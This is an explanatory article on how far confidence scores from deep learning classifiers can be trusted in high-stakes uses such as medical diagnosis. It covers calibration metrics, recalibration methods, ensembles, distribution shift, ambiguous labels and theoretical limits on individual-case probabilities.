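# How Far Single Outputs of Deep Learning Classifiers Can Be Trusted in High-Stakes Decisions

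## What does a classifier's confidence score mean?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might label a chest scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or label a photograph of a face as one of the people in a police database. A deep learning classifier uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers that control those steps, called weights, using examples that people have already labelled. Along with its answer, the network outputs a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1.

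A doctor who sees "tumour, 0.94" on a screen will probably take it to mean a 94% chance of a tumour. That reading is sometimes close to right, but the way the classifier computes the score does not guarantee it.

### From an input to a score

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network small enough to follow from end to end. It has about 11 million weights and sorts colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. Its earlier layers turn each image into a feature vector, a list of 512 numbers that summarises the image. The final layer turns this vector into ten logits, one raw score per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 features plus a constant and can be any number, positive or negative.

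A function named softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a network gives a scan logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three possible classes, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which total 58.3. Dividing each exponential by the total gives softmax outputs of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounding pushes the sum slightly over 1). The network predicts the class with the largest output, 0.94. This output is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, and is the usual measure of confidence.

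Softmax turns any logits into numbers that look like probabilities, even the logits of an untrained network with random weights. The scores also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top class's score from 0.94 to 0.997, although nothing about the scan has changed. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a decade of warnings on this point, beginning with Gal and Ghahramani, who wrote in 2016 that people often mistake softmax output for the model's confidence.

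### What training rewards

During training, the network processes a labelled example, a loss function measures how bad the output is, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score on the right class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.07 if the top-scoring class is right, and about 3.1 if the class with a score of 0.05 is right. The loss reaches zero only at a score of 1, so larger logits still lower it even when the network already classifies a training example correctly.

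There is a reasonable argument that training with cross-entropy should still produce accurate probabilities. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so if 70% of the scans with a certain appearance show tumours, the average loss over those scans is lowest at a score of exactly 0.7. With unlimited data, a network that could output any number for any input would learn the true frequencies.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show where the argument fails. Real training searches only among the functions that a given model can compute, and their counterexample uses logistic regression, a one-layer relative of the neural network. Suppose two classes are equally common and each input is a single number. Inputs of the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs of the second evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two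 classes are equally likely, so the correct score there is 0.5. But logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss gives the second class a score well above 0.5 at an input of 0.8. The model's scores therefore do not match the frequencies, even though it has minimised a proper loss.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a model's scores match the frequencies if and only if no after-the-fact adjustment of the scores could lower the loss on the whole population of cases. They suspect that networks with very large training sets come close to meeting this condition, because their loss on the training data is nearly the same as their loss on the population. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost exactly, and their two losses diverged.

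That explanation is plausible, but it is less reassuring for specialised uses. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that models with good confidence scores after their initial training tend to lose them during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a specific task. They also split the loss into a part that reflects over- or underconfidence and a part that reflects how poorly the scores separate the classes. These parts reach their minimums at different points in training, so the common practice of stopping when the total loss is lowest leaves neither part at its minimum.

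Checking whether 0.94 corresponds to a frequency therefore requires measurements on cases that the network did not train on, since a network can memorise its training examples. Gogulapati used 45,000 images for training and 2,000 others to choose the best version of the network. Another 3,000 were used to build and adjust the scores, including a calibration set of 1,000 for setting thresholds. In the final test, on 10,000 further images, the network got 708 wrong, an accuracy of 92.92%.

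### Four properties of a reliable score

A confidence score can be reliable in several different senses, and a classifier's scores can be reliable in one sense but not the others.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and long-run frequency. A classifier is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

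This version applies only to the class with the highest score. A stricter version, which *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls canonical calibration, applies the same requirement to the scores of all classes together. The difference matters when a doctor uses the score for another class, such as a 30% risk of a disease.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that it "tells you how many events will occur, without telling you which ones." Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that two calibrated forecasters can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30% without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. They also warn that a disease-risk model can be calibrated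 over all patients but badly miscalibrated for the few with a particular medical history.

Ranking is a classifier's ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Anyone who plans to act on the confident answers and send the rest to a specialist relies on this ability. In an invented example of how much ranking and calibration can differ, three classifiers process the same 1,000 scans, and each gets 900 right.

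| Classifier | Confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on all 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | Yes | 50% |
| B | 0.98 on 800 scans | 784 of 800 | Yes | 86% |
| | 0.58 on 200 scans | 116 of 200 | | |
| C | 0.80 on 900 scans | 900 of 900 | No | 100% |
| | 0.70 on 100 scans | 0 of 100 | | |

All three classifiers are 90% accurate. Classifier A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user find its 100 mistakes. A user could catch every one of Classifier C's mistakes by knowing how its scores relate to its errors, even though those scores are miscalibrated.

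A classifier like Classifier A could arise in practice. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could give every "malignant" answer a score of 0.7 and every "benign" answer a score of 0.8, matching the share of each that was correct on earlier data. The classifier would do well on calibration measures, but a doctor could no longer tell a doubtful "malignant" from a clear one.

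The two faults also differ in how easily a developer can repair them. A simple adjustment of the scores makes C calibrated. No such adjustment helps A, because *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives the general rule that rescaling scores without changing their order cannot add ranking ability that the model lacks. (Methods that bring in extra information about each case sometimes can.)

A patient usually wants a guarantee about her own case. Höltgen discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure was presumably the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have arrived at another figure. Formal guarantees for classifiers also tend to describe groups rather than individual cases. Gogulapati's thresholds come with a statistical bound on the error rate among accepted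 images, and the paper states that the bound applies to a population, not to individual images.

Finally, a second doctor, a defence lawyer or a judge may want reasons they can check, and a confidence score contains none. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) calculate that, for a widely used image network with 768 features, a small change to the feature vector in 767 of the 768 independent directions leaves the MSP practically the same. Two scans can both score 0.94 even when the network has extracted very different features from them.

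### Confident errors and distribution shift

A confident error, or blunder, is a wrong answer with high confidence, where what counts as high depends on the use. If a clinic accepts every answer above 0.90 without review, it also accepts the wrong ones. Shin and Kim write that such errors "propagate silently".

A perfectly calibrated classifier gets about ten of every 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.99 wrong, so confident errors alone do not show that a classifier is badly calibrated. In the evaluation of *MLHNet-Lung*, a 2026 classifier for lung CT scans, wrong answers mostly had low confidence, averaging 0.475 against 0.963 for right answers. Among answers with confidence between 0.80 and 1, the average confidence was 0.964 and the accuracy was 0.973, so the confidence was, if anything, slightly too low. Six wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.70.

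All these figures also rest on the assumption that the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this assumption of supervised learning "a contract". Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a classifier meets in use and those used to train and calibrate it.

A classifier's inputs can change after training. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then used on drawings of dogs. In a hospital, a new scanner with different contrast would cause a similar change. The meaning of a label can also change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how new knowledge can move the boundary between two classes while the inputs stay the same.

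The third kind of shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a score misleading even when every individual scan looks familiar. Suppose a classifier is calibrated at a specialist clinic where half the patients have a disease, and a public screening programme then uses it on a population in which 1 person in 100 has the disease. At the clinic, a score of 0.9 for "disease" meant odds of 9 to 1. In the screening programme the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so a scan that still scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

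Real shifts are often more complex than this and harder to correct. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026) compared three classifiers for diabetic eye disease. After adjusting the scores, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on the development data. On images from an outside source, the gap was 8.6 to 14.9 points, and the same adjustment hardly helped.

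### High-stakes decisions

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does one person severe harm that is hard to undo. Examples include diagnosing cancer, deciding bail, and identifying suspects. Police have already arrested innocent people after false face matches.

Legislators and governments define high-stakes uses in roughly the same way. Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act sets criteria for adding uses to the law's list of high-risk systems, including how intense the harm could be, whether people can realistically opt out, and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. Under that article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) uses the category "high-impact AI" in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. The category covers AI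 whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil liberties, health or access to public services. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosis, bail and eligibility for benefits.

Average accuracy is not enough information for high-stakes decisions, partly because it treats all mistakes as equal. If 100 out of 10,000 people have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses all 100 people who have it.

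Averages matter most to those who make many decisions. Höltgen proves that someone who acts on suitably calibrated predictions can foresee the total of gains and losses over a series of decisions, and can choose the policy with the best total. This helps a hospital, which experiences the total, but a patient experiences only one outcome and may reasonably care more about avoiding the worst one. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 1, and going without it in the rain counts as a loss of 3. Taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25% gives the best total, but a person who cares only about never getting soaked takes it whenever the chance is above zero. Both can use the same calibrated forecast. Likewise in medicine, a score of 0.94 may be enough to order another scan but far too low to justify removing an organ.

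## How closely does confidence match accuracy?

To measure calibration, a developer runs the classifier on labelled cases that were not used in training. Answers rarely have exactly the same confidence score, so the developer groups those with similar scores into bins, such as 0.90 to 1.

A reliability diagram plots the bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

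The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 88% are right, and 400 answers at 0.70 confidence, of which 66% are right. The gaps are 0.07 and 0.04, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.058. On average, the scores are about six percentage points too high. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) suggests also looking at the largest gap in any confidence bin, which here is 0.07.

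### How the bins change the result

Now suppose that 79% of the 400 less confident answers are right, instead of 66%. The classifier is then underconfident by 0.09 in this group and overconfident by 0.07 in the other, and the ECE is 0.078. But if a developer puts all 1,000 answers into one bin, the average confidence is 0.850 and the accuracy is 0.844. The ECE falls to 0.006 because the underconfidence and overconfidence mostly cancel.

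Very narrow bins can make the ECE too high because each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence is always close to 0.80, chance alone will often make seven or nine answers in a bin of ten right instead of eight. The ECE should be zero, but with bins of ten it averages about 0.10. With 1,000 answers per bin, it would average about 0.01.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that this second distortion is smaller for more accurate classifiers, so comparing models by ECE can be misleading. In one family of image networks, the more accurate models had either higher or lower ECE than the others, depending only on the number of bins. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows that many different sets of scores have an ECE of zero under one choice of bins but are not guaranteed a small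 ECE under another. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins used and the size of the test set.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared error over all cases, and lower is better. The error for each case is the sum of the squared differences between the class scores and the truth, counting the right class as 1 and the others as 0. If a scan has scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 and the first class is right, the sum is 0.06² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.007. If the second class is right, the sum is about 1.79.

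A simpler version uses only the confidence, and compares it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Applied to the three invented classifiers from the previous section, which all get 900 of 1,000 scans right, it gives a different order from the ECE:

| Classifier | ECE | Brier score (confidence only) |
|---|---|---|
| A: the same score for every scan | 0 | 0.090 |
| B: calibrated, with two levels of confidence | 0 | 0.064 |
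| C: miscalibrated, but every right answer outscores every wrong one | 0.25 | 0.085 |

C beats A on the Brier score because that score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But the score mixes several qualities, so a better one may only mean a more accurate classifier. Minderer and colleagues found that Brier scores closely followed the error rate. Reporting both measures along with accuracy is sensible.

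### Overconfidence and its correction

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated scores on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. Most of the other image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

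Deeper or wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause, but they found a possible clue in one training run. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the correct classes, got worse on the same images.

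Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the trained network's scores without changing the network itself. The developer runs the network on a calibration set, stores the logits, and finds the single positive number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on that set when every logit is divided by T before softmax. The same T is then applied to every new case.

Dividing logits of 4, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 1.6 and 1, so the top softmax score drops from 0.94 to 0.74. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and those below 1 raise it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. The order of cases by confidence also hardly changes, so temperature scaling does little to help a clinic set aside its doubtful cases.

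For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible method, fits about 10,000 numbers when there are 100 classes. It matched the calibration set too closely and raised the ECE from 0.165 to 0.255.

Temperature scaling is a special case of an older method for two-class problems, Platt scaling. If z is the logit for "disease", Platt scaling replaces the score with

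q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

and chooses a and b on the calibration set. The number a stretches or shrinks the logits, as a temperature does. The number b shifts them all in one direction, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is what remains when b is zero.

The shift b matters when a disease is rarer in use than in training. In the earlier screening example, a score of 0.9 from a classifier trained at a specialist clinic corresponded to about an 8% chance of disease. Platt scaling can make that correction with a = 1 and b = −4.6. Dividing a logit by a positive temperature never moves a two-class score across 0.5, so temperature scaling cannot make the same correction.

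Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the calibration cases by score and fits a step function that never decreases and minimizes squared error. Suppose a calibration set has five cases, with scores of 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93, and the classifier got the first and third wrong. Because the second case was right and the third was wrong despite its higher score, the method pools them and gives both a score of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With thousands of cases, the step function can follow almost any pattern of miscalibration, but here it raises 0.80 to certainty based on only two right answers.

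All three methods also depend on calibration cases that are separate from the training cases. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, screened a public collection of brain scans and found that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six networks were 94.5% to 95.6% accurate on the full test set, but 90.3% to 91.7% accurate on the 773 images that had no near-duplicate and came from patients who were not in the training data. A calibration set with the same flaw would make a network look more accurate than it is, so the fitted correction would leave its confidence scores too high for new patients.

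### Newer networks

By 2021, some of the newest image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Minderer and colleagues found this by testing 180 classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and on altered versions of it. One of these newer designs was the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, whereas older convolutional networks slide small filters across the image.

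The amount of training data did not explain the difference, since pretraining one convolutional family on 300 times as much data left its ECE essentially unchanged. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on altered ones.

Minderer and colleagues also compared two networks from one family to see whether a user should prefer accuracy or calibration when the two conflict. The first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the second had an ECE 0.009 lower. With a fixed penalty for each declined case, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of cases. Small differences in ECE may matter less than their prominence in the research suggests.

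In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three established ones (ResNet, ViT and the Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. Their confidence was too low, the opposite of the error found in 2017.

ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT, an older design (86.2% versus 81.8%), but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 versus 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated. The same patterns appeared with 25 and 50 bins as with the original 15.

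Hekler and colleagues suggest that low confidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. That is true of some decisions, but a doctor who sees a confidence of 0.80 when the right figure is 0.90 may order an unnecessary biopsy.

They then tested the networks on 97 shifted datasets. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, 10,000 new photographs gathered by the original method, and ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs selected because a ResNet misclassified them.

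As the damage grew worse, the older networks became increasingly overconfident. The newer networks also made more mistakes, but their ECE fell. Their confidence had started out below their accuracy and dropped less, so the gap narrowed. On ImageNet-V2, the newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

This improvement was partly luck, and recalibration could undo it. Recalibrating an underconfident network on ordinary photographs raises its confidence scores. On badly damaged images, the uncorrected scores had become roughly right, so the corrected scores were too high. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. The more elaborate methods also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A,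 whereas it helped ResNet and ViT on both.

For high-stakes uses, the medical part of the study matters more. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT to four biomedical datasets:

- 780 breast ultrasound images, labelled benign or malignant
- 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, in seven classes
- 109,309 scans of the retina, in four classes
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, labelled for pneumonia

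On all four medical datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. This reverses part of the 2021 finding. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections on the medical images, whereas isotonic regression and a related curve-fitting method had been the best on ImageNet.

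ConvNeXt and BEiT also lost their unusual robustness on the skin images. When the researchers added 15 kinds of damage to these images, calibration error rose along with the error rate for every network. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from initial training on huge numbers of similar photographs, not from the design of the networks. That seems plausible, but the study could not separate the effects of design, data and training method because the six networks differed in all three. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the damaged skin images, and the researchers recommend it.

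Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Most of the dataset shifts they studied were changes that occur in practice, such as a new scanner, a different staining method or another patient population. Classifiers that started from foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both with and without a shift.

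Adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set was the most effective way to protect a single network's calibration against shifts in the data. But improving calibration under shift often made it worse on ordinary cases, so a hospital has to decide which kind of case matters more.

The same difficulty affects language models. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, write that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not carry over to another. A low ECE after recalibration therefore describes one classifier on one kind of case, so a hospital with a new scanner needs to measure ECE again.

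### Building calibration into training

A developer can change the loss function so that training discourages extreme confidence, instead of correcting scores afterwards. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the right class with a slightly lower number, such as 0.95, and shares the rest among all the classes. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score of the right class. When γ = 2 and p = 0.9, the loss is only 1% of its usual value, so raising p further reduces the loss very little.

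A recent example is *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the network an extra output for an "unknown" class and combines the focal factor with a penalty on misplaced confidence. The penalty's weight is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of "unknown". If the strongest wrong class scores 0.30 and "unknown" scores 0.05, the weight is 0.25. The penalty disappears once "unknown" outscores every wrong class. The training targets also shift gradually towards the network's own earlier predictions, which makes training steadier.

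The results depend heavily on the network. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, an older convolutional design, Socrates loss reached an ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.054 to 0.122 for six other training methods. On the same images with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet, its ECE was 0.053, while the best competing method had an ECE of 0.006 and was slightly more accurate. The second comparison is arguably more relevant, since developers now often start from a pretrained network.

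Changing the loss has other drawbacks. Huang and colleagues note that it requires retraining and can reduce accuracy. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found that common calibration methods often narrow the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Their method, RefCal, first trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently, then calibrates it. On a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, adding this first step to one calibration loss cut the ECE from 0.259 to 0.079 and slightly improved the separation between right and wrong answers. But adding it to mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images, raised the ECE from 0.061 to 0.188.

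Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that special training losses are unnecessary if the developer recalibrates the model after training. These losses are most useful when no labelled cases are left for a calibration set.

### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian methods

All the methods so far produce one score from one network. A deep ensemble directly tests how much the answer would change if training had gone slightly differently. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) trained five copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their softmax outputs. If five such networks gave a scan scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.49 for "tumour", the ensemble's score would be 0.80. The spread among the five scores provides information that rescaling a single score cannot. Using five networks takes five times the computing, both in training and for every new case.

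Dropout sampling requires training only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the results. But a system that makes 30 passes per scan needs 30 times as much computing for each answer as one that makes a single pass.

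Training a Bayesian neural network aims to find a probability distribution over all the weights, rather than a single value for each weight as in ordinary training. Sets of weights that fit the data better count for more in this distribution, and the network's prediction is an average over it. The exact calculation is infeasible for networks with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it. Variational inference, for example, fits a simpler distribution that is easy to sample from.

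There is good evidence that ensembles, the simplest of the three approaches, are also the most effective. In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, they improved calibration with and without a distribution shift, regardless of the recalibration method, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test Bayesian networks, but they cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembling coped better with shifts than any single Bayesian method.

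But an ensemble is not always better calibrated than its members. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes ensembles that forecast the phases of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The individual networks were already well calibrated, and the ensembles had a higher ECE than almost all of them. Averaging makes predictions more accurate, but it also lowers the top score whenever the members disagree. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already well calibrated. The same can happen with Bayesian methods that average predictions.

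Temperature scaling corrects this fault too, although researchers differ on where to apply it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes fitting one temperature for the whole ensemble, because averaging calibrated members does not necessarily produce a calibrated ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating the members before averaging worked better when the data shifted.

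An ensemble does not guarantee better answers either. In Asare's comparison on brain scans, combining networks did not improve on the best single one. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If all the training scans from one hospital carry a wrong label, five networks may all predict that label with high confidence, and averaging their outputs will not reveal the problem.

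### When experts disagree about the label

Every measure above assumes that each case has one correct label. In practice, the label is often a majority vote. If seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion benign and three call it malignant, the dataset records only "benign". A classifier that gives "benign" a probability of 0.99 then scores well on that case, despite the disagreement among the dermatologists.

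Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that recalibration can make confidence match accuracy less closely when labels are ambiguous. They built an artificial dataset with three clusters. Two had clear labels. In the third, each point had a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another, so the majority label was always the first. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against labels drawn at random in the 70:30 proportion.

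This happens because the temperature is fitted to the recorded labels, which are majority votes. Every point in the third cluster has the same recorded label, so cross-entropy falls as the score approaches 1. Fitting to the full distribution of opinions would be better, and would put the score near 0.7. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that fitting to majority votes leads to a lower temperature than fitting to the distribution.

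Real disagreement has the same effect. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For a ResNet, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE against the human labels only from 0.050 to 0.043, while fitting the temperature to the distribution of labels reduced it to 0.015. Fitting to one randomly chosen human label per image worked just as well, because the disagreement shows up across the whole calibration set. The effect was larger for a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 100 human opinions per case. Ordinary temperature scaling left its ECE at 0.106, compared with 0.032 after fitting to the distribution.

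The evidence is weaker for medicine. Tao and colleagues also tested skin images, but they simulated the nine dermatologists for each image from typical rates of confusion between diseases. The simulation made disagreement equally likely for every image of a given disease, whereas real experts disagree more about some lesions than others.

Their approach also changes what a calibrated score means. A score of 0.7 for "benign" now means that about 70% of experts would call such a lesion benign, not that 70% of such lesions are benign, because experts can agree and be wrong. For some tasks, such as judging whether a comment is abusive, there may be nothing to measure beyond the opinions of suitable judges. But a lesion usually either is or isn't cancerous, and a biopsy can often determine which. Biopsy results are therefore a better calibration target than any number of opinions. If a hospital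 doesn't have them, it can at least keep each expert's label instead of the majority vote, and tell the doctor that the score predicts what colleagues would say.

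## Can the probability for one case be guaranteed?

Suppose a classifier reads 100 patients' scans and gives each answer 90% confidence. Fifty of the scans come from a new scanner, and the classifier gets all 50 right. The other 50 come from an old scanner, and it gets 40 right. Overall, 90 of the 100 answers are right, so the confidence score is perfectly calibrated. But it is 10 percentage points too low for patients on the new scanner and 10 points too high for patients on the old one.

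A developer who knows about the scanners can report 1.0 and 0.8 instead. But the old scanner's 50 images may also be a mixture, perhaps of 40 sharp ones that the classifier always gets right and 10 blurred ones that it always gets wrong. The developer could keep splitting the groups until each contained a single patient, but a single patient has only one outcome, so there would be no frequency to compare with the score.

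### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose no two scans are identical. In one world, every patient has a 70% chance of having a disease. In another, 70% of patients are certain to have it and the rest are certain not to, but nothing in the scans shows who has it. A researcher who collects scans and diagnoses gets the same kind of record in both worlds, a list of different scans, about 70% of them from patients with the disease. A score of 0.7 for everyone is exactly right in the first world but wrong for every patient in the second, by 0.3 for those with the disease and by 0.7 for those without.

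*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives a weather example. Rainfall records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God had picked the rainy days at random in advance.

Repeated inputs would distinguish the two worlds. If ten patients had exactly the same scan, about seven would have the disease in the first world, and either all ten or none would have it in the second. The argument therefore depends on inputs rarely repeating.

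Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, formalized this as a theorem for two-class problems. A tester has a classifier and n labelled cases drawn at random, and knows nothing else about how inputs and labels are related. The theorem assumes that every possible input has a probability below 1/(10n²), which is one in a billion for 10,000 test cases. Those cases form about 50 million pairs, so the chance that at least two have the same input is below 5%.

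The tester wants to know the average distance between the classifier's scores f(x) and the true probabilities:

error = E |f(x) − P(y = 1 | x)|

Let B be the average, over all inputs x, of the smaller of f(x) and 1 − f(x). Gao and colleagues prove that no test can pass the classifier more than two-thirds of the time when the error is zero and also pass it less than one-third of the time when the error is above B/2. If the classifier gives everyone a score of 0.7, B is 0.3, so no test can reliably tell perfect scores from scores that are off by more than 0.15 on average. In the second imaginary world, the scores are off by 0.42 on average.

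The theorem rules out certifying that scores are close to the true probabilities, even on average. The scores may still be right, and a developer can test calibration, which requires only averages over many cases. Höltgen calculates that if a method's predictions are off by 0.2 on average over a large population, the error will appear smaller than 0.05 in at most 0.4% of samples of 500 cases.

In practice, too, a classifier can be well calibrated but give inaccurate probabilities for individual cases. Gao and colleagues generated artificial documents for which they could compute the true probability of each topic. A simple classifier's scores were far from those probabilities but almost perfectly calibrated.

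### How wide an honest interval has to be

A patient might accept a range, such as "between 0.65 and 0.75". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked how narrow such a range can be if it must contain the true probability for at least 90% of new cases, whatever the relation between inputs and labels. Her theorem assumes that each individual input has probability zero, so inputs never repeat.

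If every case's outcome were certain, the true probability would always be 0 or 1, and the interval would usually have to include the correct value. The method cannot distinguish this situation from one where outcomes involve real chance, so its intervals must usually include the actual label, 0 or 1, in both. If every patient's true probability is 0.7, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 0.83. The formula does not depend on the number of training cases, so adding more would not lower this minimum.

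For a true probability of 0.99, the minimum width is only 0.05. Calibration alone also gives a useful limit near certainty. If a group of answers with a score of 0.99 is calibrated, their true probabilities differ from the score by at most about 0.02 on average. Even then, the group may consist of 99 patients whose answers were certain to be right and one whose answer was certain to be wrong.

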